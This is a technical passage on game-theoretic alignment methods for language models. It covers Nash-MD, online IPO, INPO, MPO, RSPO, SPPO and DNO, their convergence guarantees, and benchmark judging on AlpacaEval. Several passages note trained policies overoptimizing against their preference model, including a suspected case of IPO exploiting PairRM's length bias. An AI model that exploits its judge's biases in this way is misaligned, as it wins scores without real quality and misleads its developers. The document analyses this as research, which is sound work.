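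The comparison with RLHF does show a sign of overoptimization. Self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF when the judge was the preference model used in training, but 48.9% when PaLM 2 was the judge. The RLHF policy was trained on a reward model instead, so it had not been optimized for the preference model. Munos and colleagues did not claim that their approach beats RLHF, and they had not tuned the methods individually.

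### Online IPO and IPO-MD

The same equilibrium can be reached with a loss on pairs of answers, as Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, showed. IPO, which brings the gap between the winner's and loser's log-ratios to a fixed size, normally trains on a fixed dataset. In *online IPO*, the current policy writes both answers, and the preference model labels them. With $w(y) = \ln(\pi(y)/\mu(y))$, the loss for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ is

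$$\left(w(y_w) - w(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

If the preference model gives $y$ a probability $p$ of beating $y'$, the average loss over both possible labels is smallest when $w(y) - w(y') = (p - \tfrac12)/\tau$. In the three-answer example with $\tau = 0.1$, A would have to be 4 nats above B, B 3 nats above C, and A 2 nats *below* C, which no policy can satisfy all at once.

The squared loss finds a compromise, giving more weight to pairs that the policy samples more often. When the policy and its samples agree, the compromise is

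$$w(y) - w(y') = \frac{P(y \succ \pi) - P(y' \succ \pi)}{\tau},$$

which is the equilibrium condition again. In the example, A ends up 0.56 nats above B and 0.03 above C. The training program never estimates a win rate, because averaging over many pairs has the same effect. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as self-play in the regularised game.

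Online DPO's solution generally differs from the regularised equilibrium. If one of two answers wins 90% of the time, the equilibrium separates their log-ratios by $0.4/\tau$, whereas DPO separates them by $\ln 9/\tau \approx 2.2/\tau$. With two answers, the solutions agree only if each answer wins half the time. Adding a reference policy to DPO's loss is therefore not enough to solve this game.

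*IPO-MD* uses the same loss but samples both answers from the geometric mixture of the policy and the reference, with mixing weight $\beta$. It settles at the same policy as Nash-MD-PG for the same $\tau$ and $\beta$. For $\beta > 0$, the mixture of this trained policy and the reference is an equilibrium of the regularised game with a larger penalty, $\tau/(1-\beta)$, but the trained policy itself is not an equilibrium. With $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the mixture is the equilibrium for a penalty of 1.33, and the trained policy lies further from the reference than the mixture does.

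Calandriello and colleagues also compared the methods on summarisation, with a 770-million-parameter policy, a 3-billion-parameter preference model and PaLM 2 as the judge. They tuned each method separately and trained it with three random seeds. Online IPO beat online DPO 60.8% of the time, Nash-MD-PG 62.1% of the time and a standard RL baseline 79.1% of the time. It beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, so mixing made no clear difference here.

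Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD aim at the same policy when their settings match, yet IPO-MD won 60.8% of their comparisons. The likely reason is that IPO-MD learns more efficiently, using both answers in a pair for each update while Nash-MD-PG uses only one. The chosen settings may also have differed. The large lead over RL calls for more caution because Calandriello and colleagues selected the RL baseline after 10,000 steps but searched up to 30,000 steps for the other methods.

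### INPO

INPO, introduced in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, uses *online mirror descent*, a standard method for learning in repeated games. Its update for the regularised game is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

This method differs from Nash-MD only in its opponent, which is the current policy instead of the mixture. Its fixed point is therefore the exact equilibrium at any step size, although the policy may circle that point if the steps are too large.

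INPO trains on pairs, as online IPO does, so it needs neither the normaliser nor a separate win-rate estimate for each answer. Its loss is

$$\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - (1-\eta\tau)\ln\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \eta\tau \ln\frac{\mu(y_w)}{\mu(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first of the two middle terms keeps the new policy near the current policy, and the second keeps it near the reference policy. If $\eta\tau = 1$, the current policy's term disappears and the loss becomes the IPO loss on that round's samples. If $\tau = 0$, the reference policy's term disappears and the loss becomes a pairwise version of the multiplicative weights update that SPPO and DNO approximate.

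The derivation requires pairs drawn at random from the current policy, because the average over pairs reproduces the win rate only under that sampling. INPO instead uses a knockout tournament to select an apparent best and worst answer. This gives clearer training examples, but the policy that minimises the loss on them is no longer exactly the one defined by the update. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) keeps the game and changes the learning rule to obtain a faster theoretical convergence rate.

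### Moving the reference policy

A fixed reference policy keeps the equilibrium away from that of the original game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), or MPO, removes this obstacle by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. It builds on magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference acts as a "magnet" and each step maximises

$$\eta\, P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \eta\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

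Solving for the new policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \Big[\pi_t(y)\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)\Big]^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

After a number of these steps, MPO sets $\mu$ to the latest policy and continues.

Each reset creates a new game with a new equilibrium. Suppose the training solves each game exactly in the three-answer example, with $\tau = 0.1$ and an even starting policy. The equilibria of the first three games give A, B and C these percentages:

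- 39, 23 and 38 with the original reference policy
- 36, 20 and 44 after one reset
- 33, 21 and 46 after two resets

They are moving towards the original game's equilibrium of 33, 22 and 44.

With the resets, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stage, but no longer limits its total distance from the starting model. This may suit a developer who trusts the preference model on all answers, but one who trusts it only on answers like the starting model's should keep the original reference policy.

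### RSPO and the comparison of penalties

KL divergence is only one way to measure distance. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Regularized Self-Play Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared several by adding a penalty $R$ to SPPO's squared-error loss:

$$L_{\text{RSPO}} = L_{\text{SPPO}} + \lambda\,R(\pi_\theta, \mu).$$

The method, RSPO, leaves the rest of SPPO unchanged. One of the penalties is *reverse KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$, the KL divergence used so far. It averages over the trained policy's answers, so it penalises giving answers that the reference policy rarely gives. *Forward KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference policy's answers and penalises dropping them. The *chi-squared* penalty averages the squared relative change in probability, so it is far more sensitive to rare answers.

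For example, suppose the reference policy gives an odd answer once in a million times and the trained policy gives it half the time. Reverse KL is then about 6.2 nats and forward KL about 0.7, while the chi-squared penalty, with the factor of one half that Tang and colleagues use, is about 125,000. They clipped the gradients of the chi-squared penalty, and of one version of forward KL, to keep training stable. Clipping removes much of the chi-squared penalty's sensitivity to such shifts, so their experiment doesn't test it at full strength.

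The experiments followed SPPO's original set-up, training Mistral-7B-Instruct on PairRM's judgments for three iterations. The table gives the length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after each iteration. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the answers to one prompt share, so a lower score means more diverse answers.

| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Final Self-BLEU |
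|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 0 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 0.758 |
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 25.5 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 0.691 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 24.9 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 0.760 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 0.739 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 0.1 and 0.5 | 23.2 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 0.714 |

The forward KL figures use *importance sampling*, which reweights the current policy's answers to estimate an average over the reference policy's answers. Sampling directly from the reference policy instead lowered the win rate below SPPO's.

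Reverse KL accounts for most of the improvement in both win rate and diversity. Adding forward KL raised the LC win rate by only another 1.2 points and made the answers less diverse. Tang and colleagues combined the two because a stronger reverse KL penalty made answers longer, while a stronger forward KL penalty made them shorter. A stronger chi-squared penalty also made answers longer. Answers from the policy trained with both KL penalties averaged 2,286 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO and 1,676 for the original model.

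The results on other models support adding reverse KL alone, but not combining it with forward KL. On Llama 3 8B, the final LC win rate was 38.8% for SPPO, 43.7% with reverse KL and 41.8% with both penalties. Forward KL alone lowered the win rate to about 37%. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, reverse KL added only 1.3 points.

The Mistral comparison probably makes the best result look better than it is. Tang and colleagues studied the penalty strengths on AlpacaEval itself, where reducing the forward KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the combined method's score from 35.4% to 32.2%. On UltraFeedback prompts, overall quality scores from a separate reward model, ArmoRM, were almost the same, at 0.716 for SPPO, 0.718 for reverse KL and 0.719 for the combined method.

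### Did the penalty hold the policy back?

The gain from reverse KL is fairly well supported, but the usual explanation, that the penalty stops the policy from drifting too far, fits the numbers poorly. If the policy settles, RSPO with reverse KL satisfies the equilibrium condition with

$$\tau = \frac{\lambda}{2\eta}.$$

SPPO's default $\eta$ is 1000, and Tang and colleagues describe RSPO as keeping existing settings unchanged. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the effective $\tau$ is then 0.00025, or 0.0005 if their code omits a factor of one half from the KL estimate. Either way, the penalty is at least 16 times weaker than in the Nash-MD experiment.

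The penalty also has a small effect on a single update. For an answer with a win rate of 0.9, SPPO's gradient starts with a factor of 800. Once the answer's log-probability is 10 nats higher than under the reference policy, the penalty adds a factor of 5 to 10 in the opposite direction, or about 1% of that initial size. This is a rough calculation from the published formulas, and the code may scale the two terms differently.

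On held-out prompts, PairRM preferred the combined RSPO policy to SPPO's 57% of the time. This also raises doubt about whether the added terms held the policy back, since a penalty that does so should normally lower its win rate under the preference model. The terms may instead have made training more effective, perhaps by keeping the samples varied. A developer can check by measuring the KL divergence from the starting model with and without the penalty.

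### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Likewise, a value of $\tau$ that works for one method may not work for another. Munos and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.02, while Calandriello and colleagues tried 0.1 to 10 for IPO on a very similar task. RSPO's $\lambda$ can only be interpreted together with its $\eta$.

A limit on the KL divergence is easier to reason about. At the equilibrium, switching to the reference policy cannot raise the player's payoff, which implies

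$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) \le \frac{P(\pi \succ \mu) - \tfrac12}{\tau} \le \frac{1}{2\tau}.$$

A $\tau$ of 0.05 is therefore enough to keep the equilibrium policy within 10 nats of its starting model on average over prompts. A $\tau$ of 0.008 allows up to 62.5 nats, and a $\tau$ of 10 allows only 0.05, which leaves almost no room to learn. The bound applies at equilibrium, so a policy can exceed it during training.

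A large $\tau$ keeps good but uncommon answers uncommon. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers use a better approach, and the preference model ranks them above the rest 90% of the time. The equilibrium policy multiplies their odds by $e^{0.4/\tau}$, so it uses the better approach only 1.5% of the time at $\tau = 1$, but 36% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 97% at $\tau = 0.05$. The penalty applies equally to good answers and to answers that the preference model overrates, so lowering $\tau$ lets the policy move further towards both.

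Calandriello and colleagues found that online IPO and online DPO performed similarly at small values of $\tau$, but IPO's performance fell much faster as $\tau$ rose. This is partly because IPO's target separation between two answers is smaller at the same $\tau$. When one answer is preferred 90% of the time, it is less than a fifth of DPO's. Stronger regularisation also made IPO take longer to reach its best performance, so stopping every run after the same small number of steps can make a larger $\tau$ look worse than it is.

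A reasonable way to choose $\tau$ is to set an upper limit on the KL divergence, use the bound to calculate a first value, and then try values several times larger and smaller. A judge other than the preference model should choose between the resulting policies, because the preference model's own win rate will usually favour a weaker penalty. The prompts used for this choice should not be in the final benchmark.

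## What the convergence guarantees cover

Researchers have proved that idealised versions of these methods approach an equilibrium. Some of the theorems apply to the average of all the policies so far and others to the final policy, and most assume that each update is computed exactly. The theorems often require thousands of rounds, while published runs usually stop after three. They all take the preference model's probabilities as given, so a proof that the policy improves shows only that the preference model will rate it higher.

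### A policy that circles while its average settles

The multiplicative weights update, which SPPO and DNO approximate, shows why it matters which policy a theorem covers. The table applies this update exactly to the earlier example with cyclic answers A, B and C, starting from equal probabilities with $\eta = 1$. The equilibrium is 33.3% A, 22.2% B and 44.4% C.

| Rounds | Current policy (A, B, C, in %) | Its duality gap | Average policy (A, B, C, in %) | Its duality gap |
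|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0.13 | – | – |
| 20 | 31.5, 11.0, 57.5 | 0.09 | 42.5, 18.9, 38.6 | 0.057 |
| 40 | 30.7, 41.4, 27.9 | 0.22 | 32.2, 22.5, 45.3 | 0.014 |
| 60 | 34.8, 6.0, 59.2 | 0.10 | 37.6, 21.2, 41.2 | 0.023 |
| 80 | 16.7, 53.4, 29.9 | 0.31 | 32.5, 21.4, 46.1 | 0.016 |

The current policy completes a circle about every 40 rounds, and each circle is wider than the last. The KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy rises in every round, from 0.04 nats at the start to 0.10 after 40 rounds and 0.21 after 80. With a smaller $\eta$, the circles widen more slowly, but no constant $\eta$ makes this policy spiral inwards.

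The average policy settles because the highs and lows of the circling policy cancel. With $\eta = 1$, an answer's log-weight is the sum of its winning margins against all the policies so far. After 80 rounds B has the largest sum, 0.65, which is an average margin of 0.008 per round, so B beats the average policy only 50.8% of the time. The sums rise and fall as the policy circles, while the number of rounds keeps growing.

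### SPPO's proof

Wu and colleagues turn this cancellation into a theorem using the classical idea of *regret*, the difference between what the best single rival would have won against the sequence of policies and what the policies won themselves. In self-play every policy wins exactly half its contests against itself, so the regret relative to a rival $\pi$ in round $t$ is $P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12$. Averaged over $T$ rounds, this is the margin by which $\pi$ beats the average policy $\bar\pi_T$, so if an algorithm has low regret, no rival beats its average policy by much.

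To bound the regret, follow the KL divergence from the rival to the current policy. The update rule changes it by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) = \eta\,P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t.$$

A rival that beats the current policy by a wide margin thus pulls the next policy towards itself. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average one half, so a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) gives $\log Z_t \le \eta/2 + \eta^2/8$. Adding up all $T$ rounds, and using the fact that a KL divergence cannot fall below zero, gives

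$$P(\pi \succ \bar\pi_T) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The duality gap is twice the largest such margin. A larger step size shrinks the first term but increases the second. A step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ balances them and makes the gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Wu and colleagues use a slightly looser inequality from a 1999 paper by Freund and Schapire, so their bound on the gap has $\eta/2$ where this version has $\eta/4$.

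The theorem assumes that the model can represent each updated policy and that training finds it. It also uses the true normaliser and exact win rates. It does not cover the simplified loss that Wu and colleagues minimised, which replaces the normaliser with a constant.

### The bound in numbers

The figures here are calculations from the bound above, not results from any of the papers. With the best step size, the bound on the gap is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}/T}$, where KL is the distance from the starting model to the furthest rival under consideration. Take rivals within 50 nats. One such rival draws only on a set of answers that the starting model gives once in $5 \times 10^{21}$ tries. To guarantee a gap of 0.1 against all of them, so that none wins more than 55% of the time, takes

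$$T = \frac{2 \times 50}{0.1^2} = 10{,}000 \text{ rounds},$$

with $\eta = 0.2$. Wu and colleagues' looser version needs 20,000. A rival that always gives one particular 300-token answer may be 300 nats away, which raises the figure from 10,000 to 60,000. Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

With three rounds and the best step size, the bound on the gap is 5.8 for rivals within 50 nats of the starting model. The gap can never exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Three rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 only against rivals within 0.015 nats, which are almost identical to the starting model. With SPPO's actual $\eta$ of 1000, the second term of the bound alone is 250.

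Training can still work when the bound is empty, because the bound has to hold for every possible preference table and can be loose for a particular one. In the three-answer example, after 80 rounds at $\eta = 1$, the bound on the gap is 0.28 and the true gap is 0.016. But a developer can't use the theorem to show that a three-round run has come close to equilibrium, and needs measurements for that.

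### DNO and improvement at every step

Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that DNO converges only on average and might need many iterations. They argue that another property matters more in practice, which is that each exact update beats the policy before it. The updated policy maximises its win rate against $\pi_t$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_t$. Staying put would score exactly one half, so the maximum is at least that, and

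$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

In the first round of the example, with $\beta = 1$, the new policy beats the old one 50.2% of the time, and the formula guarantees 50.1%.

When preferences are cyclic, each policy can beat the previous one and still lose to earlier ones. All 80 rounds in the table satisfy the inequality, yet the policy after round 80 loses to the starting policy in 51.7% of contests and to the policy after round 50 in 55.7%. Rosset and colleagues suggest deploying whichever iteration does best on validation data, which protects against this if the validation includes contests with the early policies.

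Real updates are not exact, and their Theorem 1 bounds the error. It uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers. For one iteration, the average squared distance between the trained policy and the exact update is at most of order

$$\frac{C_t\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

$N$ is the number of training pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $R_{\max}$ limits the size of the quantities being fitted. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound on the distance itself. The coefficient $C_t$ measures coverage and is large when the trained policy and the exact update differ mainly on answers that rarely appear in the training pairs, because training then has little chance to correct the difference.

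Rosset and colleagues conclude from the coverage term that the pairs should come from policies close to the current one, which gives a theoretical reason for generating fresh answers in each iteration. Their theorem applies to the loss they derived, but they trained with the DPO loss instead. They also expect the errors of successive iterations to add to the error in Swamy and colleagues' theorem on the average policy, but they don't prove a combined rate.

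### Guarantees for the final policy

A penalty for distance from the reference policy can stop the circling. Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, mixes the policy with the reference policy before each update, and this pulls it inwards. Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium to the policy in round $t$. The same steps as in SPPO's proof, with the mixing added, give

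$$D_{t+1} \le (1 - \eta\tau)\,D_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Each round removes a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the distance and may add a small error. With a constant step size, the distance falls by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of about $\eta/(8\tau)$. With suitably shrinking steps, it keeps falling and is at most $1/(2\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ rounds.

The penalty strength strongly affects this rate. At $\tau = 0.1$, about 500 exact rounds bring the policy within 0.1 nats of equilibrium. At $\tau = 0.008$, the value used in the summarisation experiment, the bound requires about 78,000. That experiment ran for 10,000 gradient steps, each a noisy fraction of an exact round. A weak penalty keeps the regularised equilibrium close to the original one but slows the guaranteed convergence.

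*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the penalty comparison in the previous section, also proves a last-iterate theorem. It shows that adding any of a family of penalties to SPPO's loss makes the last iterate converge to the regularised equilibrium, but it doesn't state a rate. The theorem requires $\eta \le \tau$. If the experiments kept SPPO's $\eta$ of 1000, their $\eta$ was several orders of magnitude too large for the theorem to apply.

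The theorem also requires the penalty to curve at least as steeply as the divergence that limits each step. Tang and colleagues' implementation uses reverse KL as that divergence, so a reverse KL penalty meets the condition. A direct calculation shows that forward KL alone fails it at any policy that gives two or more answers a higher probability than the reference policy does. The chi-squared penalty fails it where two or more answers have a lower probability than under the reference policy. The theory therefore supports reverse KL, the penalty that did best on its own in the experiments, but it assumes step sizes that the experiments did not use.

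### Last-iterate results without a lasting penalty

Newer methods reach the original equilibrium with the final policy. The strongest rate belongs to *optimistic multiplicative weights*, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, analysed for preference games. The ordinary update reacts to the latest win rates. The optimistic one assumes that their latest change will continue:

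$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\big[2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

Near the equilibrium of the three-answer game with $\eta = 1$, the ordinary update spirals outward, and each circle ends about 1.7 times as far from the equilibrium as it began. The optimistic update adjusts for the turn in advance, which is enough to make it spiral inward, with each circle ending about 0.6 times as far out as it began.

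Chen and colleagues proved that the policy approaches equilibrium geometrically after an initial *burn-in* period. The result requires $\eta$ times the largest winning margin to be below one half, so $\eta$ must be below 1.25 in the example. Earlier work had required a unique equilibrium and allowed the burn-in to grow exponentially with the problem's constants. Chen and colleagues dropped the uniqueness condition and reduced the growth to polynomial.

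Their remaining assumption, that some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability, is hard to accept for language models. No answer can beat an equilibrium more than half the time, and the win rates of the equilibrium's own answers average one half, so each of those answers must win exactly half its contests against the equilibrium. Under this assumption, even gibberish would have to tie with the equilibrium. The burn-in bound also grows with the sixth power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives any answer. That factor is about 8,300 in the three-answer game and would be astronomical with all possible 300-token answers. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof that the last iterate of this and many similar algorithms can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in zero-sum games with two actions.

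Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial games with 10 answers and on larger ones with 100 answers, where the policy was a small neural network. The method converged geometrically in the small games and did best in the larger ones, while methods with a penalty stalled at a distance from the solution that depended on the penalty's strength. SPPO failed to converge even after an extensive search over settings. Chen and colleagues suspect that ten gradient steps per round were too few to carry out its update. They lacked the resources to train a language model.

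*Extragradient* methods make a trial update, compute the win rates at the trial policy, and use them to update the original policy. Chen and colleagues list one such method from 2025, EGPO, with a gap of order $1/T$ for its final policy in the original game. They list a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ for MPO, which periodically resets its reference policy. *Mirror prox* generalises the extragradient idea, and Tiapkin and colleagues used it in 2025 to obtain geometric convergence of the last iterate in the regularised game.

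Koriyama and Liang sharpened that result in June 2026. Their convergence rate depends on how cyclic the preferences are, whereas earlier bounds depended on how strong they are. Let $c$ be their measure of cyclicity, applied to winning margins and divided by $\tau$. With a step size of $1/c^2$, the KL divergence from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1 + 1/c^2$ each round. In the three-answer example, $c = 0.3/\tau$, so the divergence falls by 10% per round at $\tau = 0.1$ and by 0.07% at $\tau = 0.008$. The developer has to know $c$ to set the step size, and each round samples from a mixture of two policies, which is as awkward here as in Nash-MD.

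| Method | Game | Policy covered | Rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Original | Average | Gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Exact updates, small steps |
| DNO | Original | Average; each exact update also beats the previous policy | Squared fitting error of order $1/N$ per iteration | Model can represent the update; pairs cover the relevant answers |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | KL divergence of order $1/T$ | Exact updates, shrinking steps |
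| RSPO | Regularised | Last | None stated | $\eta \le \tau$; sufficiently curved penalty |
| Mirror descent (Koriyama and Liang) | Regularised | Last | Geometric | Exact updates; step size matched to cyclicity |
| MPO | Original | Last | Gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Each round solves an inner optimisation problem |
| EGPO | Original | Last | Gap of order $1/T$ | Accurate win rates |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last | Geometric after burn-in | An equilibrium that gives every answer |

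The rates for MPO and EGPO leave out logarithmic factors.

### How practice departs from the theorems

The convergence theorems for SPPO and DNO concern a mixture of policies, but developers deploy a single checkpoint. Deploying the mixture would mean storing every policy and picking one at random for each prompt, which Rosset and colleagues call unrealistic. Ten thousand checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model would take up about 140 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Three checkpoints are easy to store, but the average in the theorem includes the starting policy, so a third of the answers would come from the model as it was before this training.

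The updates also differ from the ones in the proofs. SPPO estimates each win rate from five answers and trains on two of them. The theorems update the policy on every prompt in every round, but SPPO uses new prompts in each iteration, so the policy's behaviour on old prompts changes only through generalisation. The model may also be unable to represent the exact update, because one set of parameters determines the probabilities of all answers to all prompts. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for sampled answers that cover the answer space well.

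In theory, a few rounds might still be enough. Koriyama and Liang studied a simple iteration for the regularised game, where each new policy is the best reply to the previous one. When preferences are only slightly cyclic relative to the penalty, the first round gives the ordinary RLHF solution, where each answer's reward is its average margin against the reference policy. The second round adds a correction for cycles, and later rounds change almost nothing.

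The three-answer example behaves this way at $\tau = 1$. The first round gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.356, 0.322 and 0.322, and the second gives 0.356, 0.319 and 0.325. The equilibrium is 0.355, 0.319 and 0.326. But at $\tau = 0.1$, the same iteration spirals away from the equilibrium. The argument for stopping early therefore applies when the penalty is strong or the preferences are nearly free of cycles, and in those cases the equilibrium is close to what ordinary RLHF would find anyway.

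### Guarantees in the preference model's own terms

Better updates and more rounds would close the gap between theory and practice, but the theorems would still be about the preference model's outputs. The proofs would still hold if the model preferred the worse answer in every pair.

DNO's guaranteed improvement at each step is measured by the preference model. The first round of the example raises A's share because the preference model favours A over the starting policy. If people consider A the worst of the three answers, the same update still satisfies the guarantee but makes the policy worse.

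Wu and colleagues' IPO run looks like a case of this, and they suspected it of exploiting PairRM's bias toward length. Each iteration beat the one before when judged by PairRM, whose preferences are the measure the theorems use. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, however, IPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 23.8% after the first iteration to 21.1% and then 20.1%. GPT-4-Turbo is not a perfect stand-in for people either, so these results are stronger evidence that the judges disagree than that true quality fell.

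### Is equilibrium the right target?

Even with a perfect preference model, a developer might not want a Nash equilibrium. Koriyama and Liang object that the equilibrium is pessimistic because it prepares the policy for the opponent that would best exploit it, and a deployed assistant faces no such opponent. Pásztor and colleagues object to its randomness. When no answer beats all the others, the equilibrium has to mix several, which is a drawback when users need consistent answers.

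The equilibrium mixture also need not represent groups in proportion to their size, because it depends on the margins between answers. Suppose 45% of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank them C, A, B. The equilibrium gives A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. The second group is larger than the third, but its favourite answer, B, appears a third as often as C, the third group's favourite.

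Pásztor and colleagues propose a *Stackelberg* game, in which a leader gives an answer and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Because the follower responds to the answer itself, the leader gains nothing by randomising and picks the answer that does best against its strongest rival. In the running example, the leader picks A, which wins 30% of the time against C, while B wins only 10% against A and C wins 20% against B. The follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B.

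This suits users who can ask for another answer. Suppose a population has three equal groups with the rankings above, and one user likes A best. Two samples from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three include it 70% of the time. If the leader starts at random, the leader and follower produce A within two answers 67% of the time and always within three.

The convergence guarantee for Pásztor and colleagues' leader-follower method covers only the average policy, so the method has no theoretical advantage over SPPO on convergence. In their experiments, they trained one model, starting from Qwen2.5-0.5B, to play both roles. Judged by the preference model used in training, the leader's answers tied with those of a Nash-MD-PG policy, and the follower's beat them 59% of the time. Part of the follower's gain comes from extra computation, since it needs a second generation for every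 prompt. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower had a higher LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the leader (44.6% against 35.0%) but followed checkable instructions less accurately (61.9% against 71.7%). Some of that loss probably comes from the longer prompt, since the untrained model's accuracy also fell, from 67.5% to 59.9%, when it played the follower.

Koriyama and Liang's alternative is a *Markov chain*, a process in which each answer depends only on the one before. Given an answer $y$, the chain moves to $y'$ with probability proportional to

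$$\mu(y')\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y' \succ y) - \tfrac12}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the reference policy. In the long run each answer appears with a fixed frequency, and these frequencies are the target. The chain converges to them geometrically from any starting point and without a step size to tune. Training has to produce only one sampler, which takes an answer and proposes a replacement, and a user can keep applying it until satisfied.

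When preferences are nearly free of cycles, the chain and the regularised Nash equilibrium almost agree. When cycles are strong, they differ, and the chain's frequencies depend little on the preference margins. In the running example at $\tau = 0.1$, the chain gives A, B and C 36%, 32% and 33% of the time because it keeps cycling from A to C to B and back to A. The regularised equilibrium gives B only 22.5% of the time, which seems more sensible for an answer that loses to A nine times in ten. The chain's frequencies have a duality gap of 0.12, compared with 0.03 for the equilibrium.

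The argument for the Nash policy is that, by definition, no other policy can beat it more than half the time. Neither alternative offers this for a single answer. Munos and colleagues also saw the equilibrium's randomness as an advantage, because a policy that mixes good answers keeps more diversity than one that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

If one answer beats every other, the unpenalised Nash and Stackelberg solutions both always give that answer, so the choice between them matters only where preferences are cyclic. Nash is easier to defend as the target for a model that gives only one answer. For a chat assistant whose users can reject an answer and ask again, a trained follower meets a need that the Nash equilibrium does not address.

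## Judging the reported benchmark gains

Three rounds of training are too few for the convergence theorems to guarantee anything useful, so the case for these methods rests on benchmarks. The gains over the starting models are large. Differences between methods are less reliable, because changing the judge configuration or using another team's implementation of the same method can shift a score by as much. The closest thing to a controlled comparison suggests that cyclic preferences explain little of the gain.

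### The benchmarks and their judges

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. The policy and GPT-4 Turbo both answer each one. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge: it receives the two answers in random order and returns the probability that the policy's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself.

The judge favours long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) measured this by changing only the instructions to the model. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise cut its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

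They correct for length with a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. For a given policy and prompt $x$, the log-odds of winning are

$$a + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + c\,\gamma_x.$$

Here $a$ is the policy's overall strength relative to the opponent, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much the judge rewards this policy for length, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. The length-controlled (LC) win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero.

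Suppose $a = -0.8$, $\phi = 0.5$ and the prompt term is zero. For an answer one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term adds 0.38, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 31% to 40%.

The length correction removes most, but not all, of the effect. With the same instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's LC win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1's rose from 25.3% to 30.3% when instructed to give more detail. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but one sentence in a prompt can add 5 LC points without any training.

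The regression is also unreliable when a policy's answers are nearly always much longer than the opponent's. The tanh term is then close to 1 on almost every prompt, so the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of policy quality. Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on $\phi$ to stop developers from gaming the correction by cutting answers short. Here, the penalty would cause the regression to attribute some of the effect of length to quality, making the LC win rate too high.

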